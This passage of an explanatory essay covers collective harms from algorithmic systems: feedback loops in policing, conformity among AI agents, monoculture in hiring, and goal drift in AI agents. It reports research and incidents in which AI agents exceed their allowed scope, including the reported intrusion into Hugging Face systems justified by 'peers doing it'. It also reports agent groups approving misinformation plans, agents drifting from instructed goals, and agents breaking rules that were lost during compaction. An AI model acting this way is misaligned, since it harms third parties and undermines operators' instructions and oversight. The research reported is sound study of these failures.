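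The alleged RealPage scheme involved a common vendor with access to competitors' private data, whereas the programs in Calvano's experiment had no common vendor and used only prices. The federal settlement binds only RealPage and still lets it use advertised rents, so it would not stop separately built programs that used public listings to learn to keep rents high.

### Decisions that produce their own evidence

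Decisions can also interact over time, when earlier decisions determine what data the system has for later ones. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Danielle Ensign and co-authors, 2018) models a police department that sends patrols to districts in proportion to the crimes it has recorded there. Patrols find new crimes, and the department adds them to the records it uses to assign the next patrols.

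Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with 10 recorded crimes each, and the department sends out 100 patrols per round. A patrol finds a crime on 20% of visits to North and 10% of visits to South, so North really has two-thirds of the crime. On average, the first four rounds go like this:

| Round | Patrols to North | Patrols to South | Crimes found in North | Crimes found in South | Total records, North : South |
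|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 20 : 15 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 31.4 : 19.3 |
| 3 | 62.0 | 38.0 | 12.4 | 3.8 | 43.8 : 23.1 |
| 4 | 65.5 | 34.5 | 13.1 | 3.5 | 56.9 : 26.5 |

North's share of patrols rises towards its true share of crime, which at first looks like successful learning, but then keeps rising past it. North gets 68% of the patrols in the fifth round and 77% after ten rounds, and its share approaches 100% in the long run. The department counts North's higher crime rate twice, since patrols find more crime per visit there and the department also uses its records to send more patrols there.

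The loop causes a different kind of harm when the districts are equally safe. Suppose patrols find a crime on 20% of visits to either district, but by chance the records start with 12 crimes in North and 8 in South. North then gets 60 patrols, which find 12 crimes on average, and South gets 40, which find 8. The new data match the old records on average, so each round seems to confirm the split, and the department keeps sending North 50% more patrols than South for no reason.

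In both versions, the patrols accurately record what they find and the department follows its records, so an auditor who checked each dispatch against the recorded evidence would find nothing wrong. Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they depend less on where the police are, but Ensign and co-authors found that they don't eliminate it.

Their remedy is to give a discovered crime less weight when police were more likely to be there to find it. For instance, the department could multiply the crimes that patrols find in each district by the share of patrols sent to the other. In round 4, North would add 13.1 × 0.345 = 4.5 crimes to the records and South 3.45 × 0.655 = 2.3. This is the correct ratio of two to one, and North's share of patrols settles at two-thirds. The correction works only if the department knows where it sent patrols and keeps sending some to both districts.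 It can't help if officers treat the same behaviour as a crime in North and ignore it in South.

### The same agents alone and in groups

Researchers have recently begun to test AI agents for such effects by comparing a model working alone with a group of copies of it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did this with nine language models and a hundred pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, they picked one agent at random from a group of 50, told it the others' current opinions, and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

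Let *m* be the number of agents who hold the first opinion minus the number who hold the second, divided by the size of the group. For almost all the models and topics, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority and h how much it favours the first opinion to begin with. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the probability rises from 0 to 1.

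When β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time. If the group is 48 to 2 against that opinion, the agent chooses it only about 4% of the time, so the group stays against it even though every member leans toward it. For β = 2, the equation, which physicists also use for magnets, implies that a group can get stuck like this only if the lean h is smaller than about 0.27.

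This happened with Google's Gemma 3 27B on the choice between gender self-identification and classification by biological sex. Groups that started evenly divided always moved towards self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started in favour of biological sex, almost every group stayed there. Adding 35 agents that never changed their answer could also move a group to the other side, and it stayed there after the researchers removed them. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model always returned to renewables. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents didn't get stuck on the gender question either.

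Großmann points out that "misalignment" has a narrow meaning in this study. An agent counts as aligned if it follows its own default opinion, so a group can be misaligned without doing anything harmful. The agents also didn't give each other reasons, and real agents that could argue might be easier or harder to trap.

AI agents have shown some signs of conformity outside the laboratory too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one of them from an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". But by its own account the agent was knowingly exceeding its scope, so its decision wasn't individually correct by that standard.

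The other major comparison, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), used tasks closer to ordinary office work. Großmann cites it as evidence that aligned agents can form misaligned groups. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents with different roles. They mainly used Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a published list of principles called Claude's constitution. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants to a business whose goals were in tension with ethics. For example, one task involved a regional bank that wanted higher profits, and was based on a real case in which a lender had pursued profits through discrimination. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides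 which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, which an AI grader scored from 1 to 7 using principles from the constitution, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Single agents refused more often, which explains part of the gap, but without the refusals it was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for organisations on a scale from 0 to 1.

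The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split the task into parts, and an agent that only had to search the web or project revenue rarely thought about what the whole proposal would do to people. Some agents with broader roles did object, but the others ignored their emails and eventually stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent that had built a fairly balanced ranking system approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. (Adding reviewers, the obvious form of peer oversight, didn't close the gap.)

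The result depends a lot on the model. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 (on a 0-to-1 scale) on the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.142 on the news task, although single agents and organisations both behaved better than before. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no general gap, because single agents already scored poorly. The researchers chose tasks that set business against ethics, so these results don't measure how often organisations of agents behave worse in ordinary use.

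Großmann concludes that alignment "does not compose", so developers have to establish it again for each group, and again when the group deals with people and institutions. Others go further and worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their own institutions. Großmann concedes that none of these studies showed the individual agents to be perfectly aligned in the first place. The evidence supports the weaker claim that good results from testing one agent don't guarantee good results from a group, though the Opus 4.5 results show that they sometimes carry over.

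### When interaction helps, and when people can repair it

Interaction also corrects mistakes. If five agents each answer a question correctly 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. Five copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so this figure may not apply to them. In De Marzo's experiments, seeing the others' answers helped a group return to its default opinion when few members had left it, but could keep the group from returning when most had. So it's usually safer to collect every agent's answer before any of them sees the others'.

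When interaction does cause harm, people can often repair it with a price, a rule or a coordinator.

A price works if someone can measure how much each decision harms other people and charge for it. If drivers value their time at 24 dollars an hour, a 9-dollar toll on the shortcut would leave about 500 cars using it. Those drivers would need 45 minutes and the rest 67.5, for an average of 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the shortcut opened. But counting the toll as lost time, every driver would be worse off than before it opened unless the city returned the money. Closing the shortcut would be almost as good and much simpler. A toll is little use against high rents, because it is hard to tell how much of a rent comes from software reacting to other software.

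Rules work when the harm depends on something a regulator can identify and monitor. Regulators can enforce a ban on using competitors' private data, for example, because they can check what data a program uses. A ban on learning from public prices would be much harder to enforce, and would also stop shops from matching a competitor's discount.

A coordinator needs to see the whole system, have the power to change it, and want what is good for the people in it. A navigation company that served all 4,000 drivers could reserve the shortcut for 500 of them, but the others would be tempted to ignore its advice because the shortcut would save them over 20 minutes. RealPage's critics say the rental market's coordinator failed the third condition, because it saw data from many competing landlords and worked for the landlords.

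Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose combining such repairs for large networks of AI agents. Their plan has four layers: market rules that shape agents' incentives, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. They would also keep the agents' market separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and have people check what agents do before it affects the outside world. They don't expect any one layer to be enough, but argue that the layers would cover each other's weaknesses if they fail for mostly different reasons. The paper doesn't test the plan, and human checks would be hard to keep up if agents made millions of transactions a day. The separation would also come too late for software that already sets rents and petrol prices.

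## When many organisations rely on the same model

Organisations can do harm together without reacting to one another. If they use the same model, they share its mistakes, so a person it underrates will be underrated at each one she applies to.

Algorithmic monoculture is the state in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. The word comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant in a field of a single crop can kill them all. The harm that critics fear most is systemic rejection, in which every organisation a person applies to turns her down. Most of the research is about hiring, because many employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, report that over 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the vendor HireVue's algorithms in 2023. (The lawsuit Mobley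 v. Workday concerns an applicant whom many employers using one vendor's software turned down.)

### Ten employers who each reject 40%

Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. If they all use the same model for identical jobs, they all reject the same 40% of applicants. With two independent models that serve five employers each, 16% of applicants are rejected by all ten, and with five that serve two each, 1% are.

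In all these cases, each employer rejects 40% of applicants, and the average applicant gets four rejections out of ten. An auditor who visited only one employer could not tell the cases apart, and would need records that track each applicant across employers.

Independent decisions aren't always better, however. Ten employers who each drew lots would decide independently, but they would choose no better than chance. If some applicants can't do the job, good employers will agree to reject them. So it matters how much of the agreement comes from the applicants and how much from mistakes the employers share.

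### A better model that leaves every firm worse off

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that firms can end up worse off by sharing a model, even when it is more accurate than their own. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the result with two firms that each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking available to both. Under some plausible assumptions, there is always a level of accuracy for the shared ranking at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, but the two would hire better people on average if both used their own rankings.

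An invented example shows how this can happen. One candidate is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's own model puts the outstanding candidate first half the time, and the shared model does so 70% of the time. A model that misses her ranks her so low that no firm using it would hire her. The firms' own models make their mistakes independently. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

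| | The other firm uses its own model | The other firm uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses its own model | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| The firm uses the shared model | 52.5% | 35% |

In both columns the shared model is the better choice, so both firms adopt it and each has a 35% chance of hiring the candidate. If both had kept their own models, each would have had a 37.5% chance. With separate models, the second firm may find her when the first misses her, so her chance of a job is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. With the shared model, the second firm repeats the first one's result, so her chance is 70%. A firm that switches ignores this loss because much of its gain comes from hiring her before its rival can. The drivers in Braess's road network faced a similar problem when they all took the shortcut.

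The trap exists only if the shared model would find her between two-thirds and three-quarters of the time. Above that range, both firms would gain from sharing the model, and below it, a firm whose rival used the model would do better to keep its own. The loss in the example is also small, and Hedden and Raghavan think this is typical. They cite a later result that when firms choose their models freely, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and the gap is usually much smaller.

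### Three million applicants and one vendor

The largest body of evidence from real hiring is a set of records that Bommasani and colleagues obtained from the vendor pymetrics. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games that pymetrics designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to tell at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications fall short. A typical position attracts about 2,400 applications, so a recruiter is unlikely to look at the ones that the model doesn't recommend.

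This is a partial monoculture. Most clients have their own model, but 42 models served more than one employer, pymetrics built all the models in the same way, and 12 of the games are the same for every position. Pymetrics also stores each person's results and reuses them for 330 days, so one poor performance can affect an applicant's later applications.

Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation at all. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this is about 21 people. There is much more data on shorter searches. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, about 10% got no recommendation. If each application had failed independently at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. (This comparison is rough, because some positions reject more people than others. The researchers' own baseline allows for that, and the real rate was still significantly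 higher.)

For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment by Patrick Kline and co-authors, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. Among applicants with ten applications, 3.2% got no reply, about the same share as at pymetrics. But these companies called back only about a quarter of applicants, so chance alone would have left 6.4% without a reply. The 4% at pymetrics is striking only because its models approve more than half of all applications.

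Bommasani and colleagues can't tell from this comparison how much of the extra agreement comes from employers sharing a vendor, because they had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. Kline's team made their invented applicants about equally attractive to employers, but real applicants differ, and even employers with nothing in common will tend to reject the same weak ones.

Applying more widely would have helped. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, as if each person had applied for all the corresponding jobs. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. Since nobody applies for that many jobs, the researchers also ran a more realistic version. For each person, they drew models at random from a pool containing those that had assessed that person and every model that shared an applicant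 with one of those. A person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently. A recommendation only gets an applicant as far as a human recruiter.

### A total that passes and parts that fail

Bommasani and colleagues also checked the models for racial disparities. American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a hiring process has "adverse impact" if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. With all positions combined, pymetrics's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes.

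But the official guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 failed, and 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions failed, and 15% of their applications went to those positions.

Pooling results across positions can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose hiring software recommends 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants for one position, a ratio of 0.67. For a second position, with the same number of applicants from each group, it recommends 70% and 60%. The pooled rates are 55% and 60%, a ratio of 0.92, but the second position doesn't help a Black applicant who wanted the first job. In most cases of collective harm, each decision looks acceptable and the harm shows only in the total, but here an auditor who looked only at the total would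 miss it. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and the city's worked example seems to pool a vendor's data in this way.

These figures have limits. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race. Failing the four-fifths rule can start an investigation but doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The data come from a single vendor, end in 2022 and don't show which applicants the employers hired. Games may also work quite differently from software that reads CVs.

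### Different language models, similar mistakes

Employers who screen CVs with language models can choose among many developers, but this may not solve the problem because different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

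Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had made them. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, good models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Still, if all good models tend to make the same mistake, an employer won't catch it by running a second one.

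Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. In one simulation, 20 firms offered the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a mix of all 20 models, about 20% got none. If the firms had chosen at random, it would have been 0.3%. Variety therefore helped a great deal, but it left the market far from independent. (Some of the 20% may simply have been unsuited to the job.)

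Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, studied which job applicants are rejected by many language models at once. They tested ten open models, each from a different developer, in two versions. The base version is trained only to predict text, and the post-trained version is trained further to act as an assistant. In each test, a model was given a vacancy and two short invented profiles and asked whom to interview. The researchers changed the name and graduation year on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age, and ran 121,600 such tests on each version of each model. They counted a profile as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose it less than half the time.

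The base versions excluded 5.6% of profiles and the post-trained versions 17.3%. Ten models choosing at random would exclude about 1%, and ten that always agreed would exclude about half, since each choice rejects one of two profiles. Most of the increase seems to come from better judgement. The post-trained models gave more weight to how well a profile's job titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy, so they agreed more about who was qualified.

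The same profiles appeared with every combination of race, gender and age, so better judgement can't explain the differences between groups. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of profiles when the dates suggested an older applicant and 14.5% when they suggested a younger one. Post-training made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to pick older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. Post-training caused no such consistent shift for race or gender, and the models generally leaned towards Black and female applicants.

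The profiles were much shorter than real CVs, and the researchers chose models small enough to run on a single chip. All ten models got the same instructions, whereas real employers would write their own. The results are better evidence that separate developers can introduce the same bias than they are of how many older people it keeps out of work.

### Whether monoculture leaves more people without jobs

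Hedden and Raghavan think the worry about systemic rejection is mistaken, although Raghavan helped to prove the 2021 result against monoculture. Their main argument is that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, however many models the employers use. When a firm's favourite candidate takes another job, the firm moves down its list, so someone whom one firm rejects may well get an offer from another.

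Monoculture changes who misses out, but not always for the worse. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C, and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so A and C get jobs. A year later all three reapply, and both rankings have reversed. The firms hire C and A, and B is out of work again despite never ranking below second. If the firms had shared one ranking and it had reversed, B would have had a job in both years, and A and C would have missed out once each. Hedden and Raghavan add that a biased model is easier to find and correct when there is only one to check.

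The argument assumes that the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to loans and college admissions, where that assumption roughly holds. But the number of claims that insurers pay isn't fixed. If every insurer used the same fraud model, a customer it wrongly suspected would be refused each time, and no insurer would have to keep approving claims until it reached hers. Even in hiring, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge, firms that all pursue the same few people may fail to fill their jobs.

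It also matters how long the same people go without work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent model would rank people higher once they gained new qualifications. This is less reassuring when a vendor reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. None of these studies followed applicants into jobs or unemployment, so the dispute about who ends up out of work rests mostly on models and simulations.

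Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that monoculture wastes information. Employers lose a second opinion, as in the example of the outstanding candidate. They also lose chances to discover mistakes, which Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling part of the objection. Suppose early bad luck gives a shared system a 20% chance of permanently rejecting a good type of candidate. If that happens, no employer who follows the system hires such people again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If five systems keep separate records and each runs the same risk independently, the chance that all five make the mistake is about 0.03%.

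They prove a version of this for people who repeatedly choose whichever of two options has the better record so far. Given enough time, groups that keep separate records are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. The effect should be weaker in hiring, because firms can't all hire the same favourite, so some must try other people. But separate models still did better than one shared model in the hiring simulations.

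One proposed remedy is for a vendor to average the scores from many models and give every firm the result. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this average led to the best hires, followed closely by separate models and then by a single ordinary model. Proponents admit that collecting everyone's information in one place may be impractical. Averaging also wouldn't help a candidate whom the average ranks near the bottom, since every firm would rank her there.

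### What deliberate diversity would cost and gain

If employers used a wider variety of models, fewer applicants would face rejection from all of them, and employers would have more chances to catch each other's mistakes. Variety also has drawbacks, including some for applicants.

Using more varied models can mean using less accurate ones. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, 15 firms filled one job each from 30 applicants. Firms did best when they used the latest model from each of five companies, although those models tend to make the same mistakes. A more varied mix that included weaker models did worse, and a single shared model, chosen at random, did worse still.

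In a larger simulated market, with 30 firms and 60 applicants, those who found work were also happier with their jobs when all firms used one model, because applicants the model rated highly could choose among several offers. Variety in hiring decisions also favours people with the time and money to send many applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of getting a job when the firms shared a model, but multiplied it by about seven when the firms chose independently at random.

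Buying models from different vendors doesn't guarantee variety. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. An employer or regulator who wants variety should therefore measure how often models agree on real cases. Using different evidence, such as a work sample at one firm and an interview at another, is probably a more reliable way to get variety.

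A cheaper option, favoured by Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, is to keep the shared model and have each firm randomise part of its screening. In the example of ten employers with one model, suppose each employer passes a random tenth of the rejected applications to a recruiter. The chance that no recruiter reads any of a rejected applicant's ten applications is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the share of applicants whom all ten employers screen out falls from 40% to 14%. Each employer reads 64 of every 100 applications instead of 60.

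Hedden and Raghavan would reply that a reading is worth little unless it leads to a job, and the model rated the four extra applicants as weak. If the model is nearly always right about them, recruiters will mostly waste their time. If it is often wrong, the extra readings would also help employers discover that. But each employer has to make its own draw. If the vendor drew once and sent the result to all ten, the same 4% of applicants would get through at every employer, while the other 36% would still be rejected by all of them.

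## How systems drift from their purpose, and why nobody notices

A hiring model that an employer tests thoroughly at launch can still be bad three years later. Systems drift from their purpose so gradually that no single decision marks the change.

Drift has at least four causes, and they need different remedies. The world may change while the model stays the same. A system may come to serve a measure of its purpose instead of the purpose itself. An organisation may come to accept deviations that used to alarm it. And an AI agent may depart from its instructions during a long task.

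### A fixed limit and rising prices

Suppose an insurer's software sends every claim for spoiled food above 320 dollars to a fraud investigator. When the insurer chose this limit, genuine claims averaged 240 dollars with a standard deviation of 40 dollars. If these claims followed a bell curve, 2.3% of honest claimants faced an investigation. Then food prices rise by 20%. Genuine claims now average 288 dollars with a standard deviation of 48 dollars, and 25% of honest claimants face an investigation under the same limit.

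Nobody has touched the software, and it applies its rule as accurately as it did before. But a claim for 330 dollars used to be a warning sign and is now fairly ordinary. Machine-learning engineers call this concept drift. (Sometimes the system's own decisions change the data, as in the feedback loop between police patrols and crime records.)

### A measurement that replaces the purpose

Now suppose the insurer wants to pay valid claims promptly and measures this by the average number of days it takes to close a claim. Sixty per cent of claims arrive complete and take one day. The other 40% lack a document and take nine days, because staff have to write to the claimant. The average is

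0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2 days.

If the software learns to refuse half of the incomplete claims on the first day, the average falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6 days. Each refusal follows the policy, which requires evidence. But 2,000 of the 10,000 claims each month now end in an immediate refusal. If four in five of those claimants would have found the missing document, the insurer turns away 1,600 valid claims a month while its main performance figure improves by more than a third.

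This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A badly chosen measure is a design mistake from the start, and it leads to drift when staff or software gradually find ways to improve the number without serving the purpose. One remedy is to track a second number that such shortcuts make worse, such as the share of refused claimants who reapply and succeed.

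### Normalisation of deviance

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They investigated, concluded the ring had thickness to spare, and approved more flights. When later boosters came back with worse damage, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted. The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued that the rings might not seal in the unusual cold, but their managers overruled them.

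Vaughan found that NASA staff had mostly followed the rules. The agency had a procedure for accepting a known risk, and staff followed it each time. The successful flights also reassured them too much. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle mission. If every mission had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 29% chance of completing the first 24 safely.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gave a more general explanation. He pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first it goes bankrupt, beyond the second its staff can't cope with the workload, and beyond the third it has accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend to push the organisation towards accidents. According to the caption of his diagram, reproduced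 in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), under strong pressures "behaviour will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance". Managers can read the accounts and staff can feel the workload, but often nobody knows where the safety boundary is until they cross it.

The clerk who approves three hundred claims a day might have started with 100. If her manager then raised the target by 10% twelve times, it would reach 314. In an eight-hour day, the first increase cuts the time for each claim by 26 seconds and the last by only 9. No single increase causes an obvious disaster, but together they cut her time per claim from nearly five minutes to about a minute and a half.

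An investigator looking into a bad decision would probably find that a clerk had skipped a step in the manual. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises Rasmussen's view that people never follow rules to the letter, so what counts as "human error" depends largely on which description of the job the investigator judges them against. The clerk may then take the blame for a system she barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

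Most of the evidence for these accounts comes from studies of organisations that had accidents. Many other organisations must have relaxed a rule without harm, but researchers have less reason to study them. A computer model in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift Rasmussen described, but this shows only that his explanation is coherent, not how often it is true.

### Measuring drift in an AI agent

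An AI agent can drift within a single task. To measure this, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. They instructed each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They divided the stocks into two groups, one for each goal, so money that served one goal couldn't serve the other. Each step of the simulation represented three months of trading.

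The agents then received news articles about more successful competitors, emails from unhappy investors and, once they had started to drift, articles praising the new strategy. These messages put pressure on the agents to change their goal, but none directly told them to do so.

The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent invests in the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it invests in them under pressure, or zero if the result is negative. An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% under pressure has a score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues also measured drift through inaction, or how many of the wrong stocks an agent still holds when it should have sold them.

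The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each setting. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from profit. All four drifted much less when the instructions called the goal their "one and only goal".

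In a harder test, agents first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions for ten steps. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted in the second. GPT-4o mini already drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had a positive drift score for its purchases in 240 runs, though it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold. In general, agents drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks.

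The agents drifted much less when the researchers replaced the first phase with one long message of the same length that repeated a single token, so distance from the original instructions doesn't seem to fully explain the drift. They drifted more when the first phase contained many examples of an agent replying with meaningless text. These results suggest that agents tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their own history, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

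### Continuing a weaker agent's work

By March 2026 newer models were largely passing the pressure test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with ten runs per model and clearer instructions. GPT-4o mini still drifted, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each tested with and without reasoning before answering.

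The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had the newer models take over for the next ten. The score depended only on the current portfolio, so an agent could recover. A portfolio with 70% of its money in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scored 0.3 whatever had happened earlier. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure on their own, continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

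When other models took over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 always eliminated the drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the current goal and spent new money on it, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, models pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude, the GPT models and both versions of Gemini switched.

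The ten-step takeover test used only one of GPT-4o mini's runs, so the results might differ with another history. In a second simulation, where agents ordered a queue of emergency patients, most of the newer models recovered much better, and only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. Still, operators hand unfinished work from one model to another, and these results suggest that a better model won't reliably correct the drift it inherits. It may be safer to give the new model the goal and the current state of the work, without the whole conversation that led there.

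A model that resists drift in one task may still drift in another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on a series of 12 programming tasks, with an instruction to favour speed over repeated security checks and comments in the code that argued for the checks. The model followed the instruction in all ten runs at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke this instruction, and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one of its ten runs.

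### Rules that disappear from the summary

Long tasks create a further problem, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of the task approaches that limit, the software around the agent usually has the model write a summary, deletes the rest of the record, and lets the model continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The agent loses any rule that the summary leaves out, unless the rule is also stored somewhere the agent can look.

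Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested this with more recent models. The agents had to recreate a program without copying the original, using the internet, or basing their version on the original's code. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the models were instructed to include lasting constraints. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

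In these runs the agents began cheating before the first summary, so losing the rules can't explain why they started. An agent that was already breaking a rule may have been less likely to include that rule in its summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a more direct effect of losing rules in staged tests of seven models. The models never broke a standing rule while the full text was available, but did so 30% of the time after compaction.

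Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions of people working with a coding agent. The next summary lost 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build from the files it has already written, but not an instruction such as "don't touch the payments folder".

Someone who judged the agents by their results would probably have missed the loss, because scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with how often compaction took place. An obvious precaution is to keep standing rules in a separate file and show them to the agent again after each compaction.

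Agents can also depart from rules they acknowledged at the start. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents using Claude Opus 4.8 each had about six days to write a research paper. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and only one agent used the paid review that both had been given. The study had only five runs. One used GPT-5.6 Sol and had many of the same problems, but the researchers don't list departing from instructions among them.

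Developers have had similar difficulties outside experiments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring whole runs, then restored limited access.

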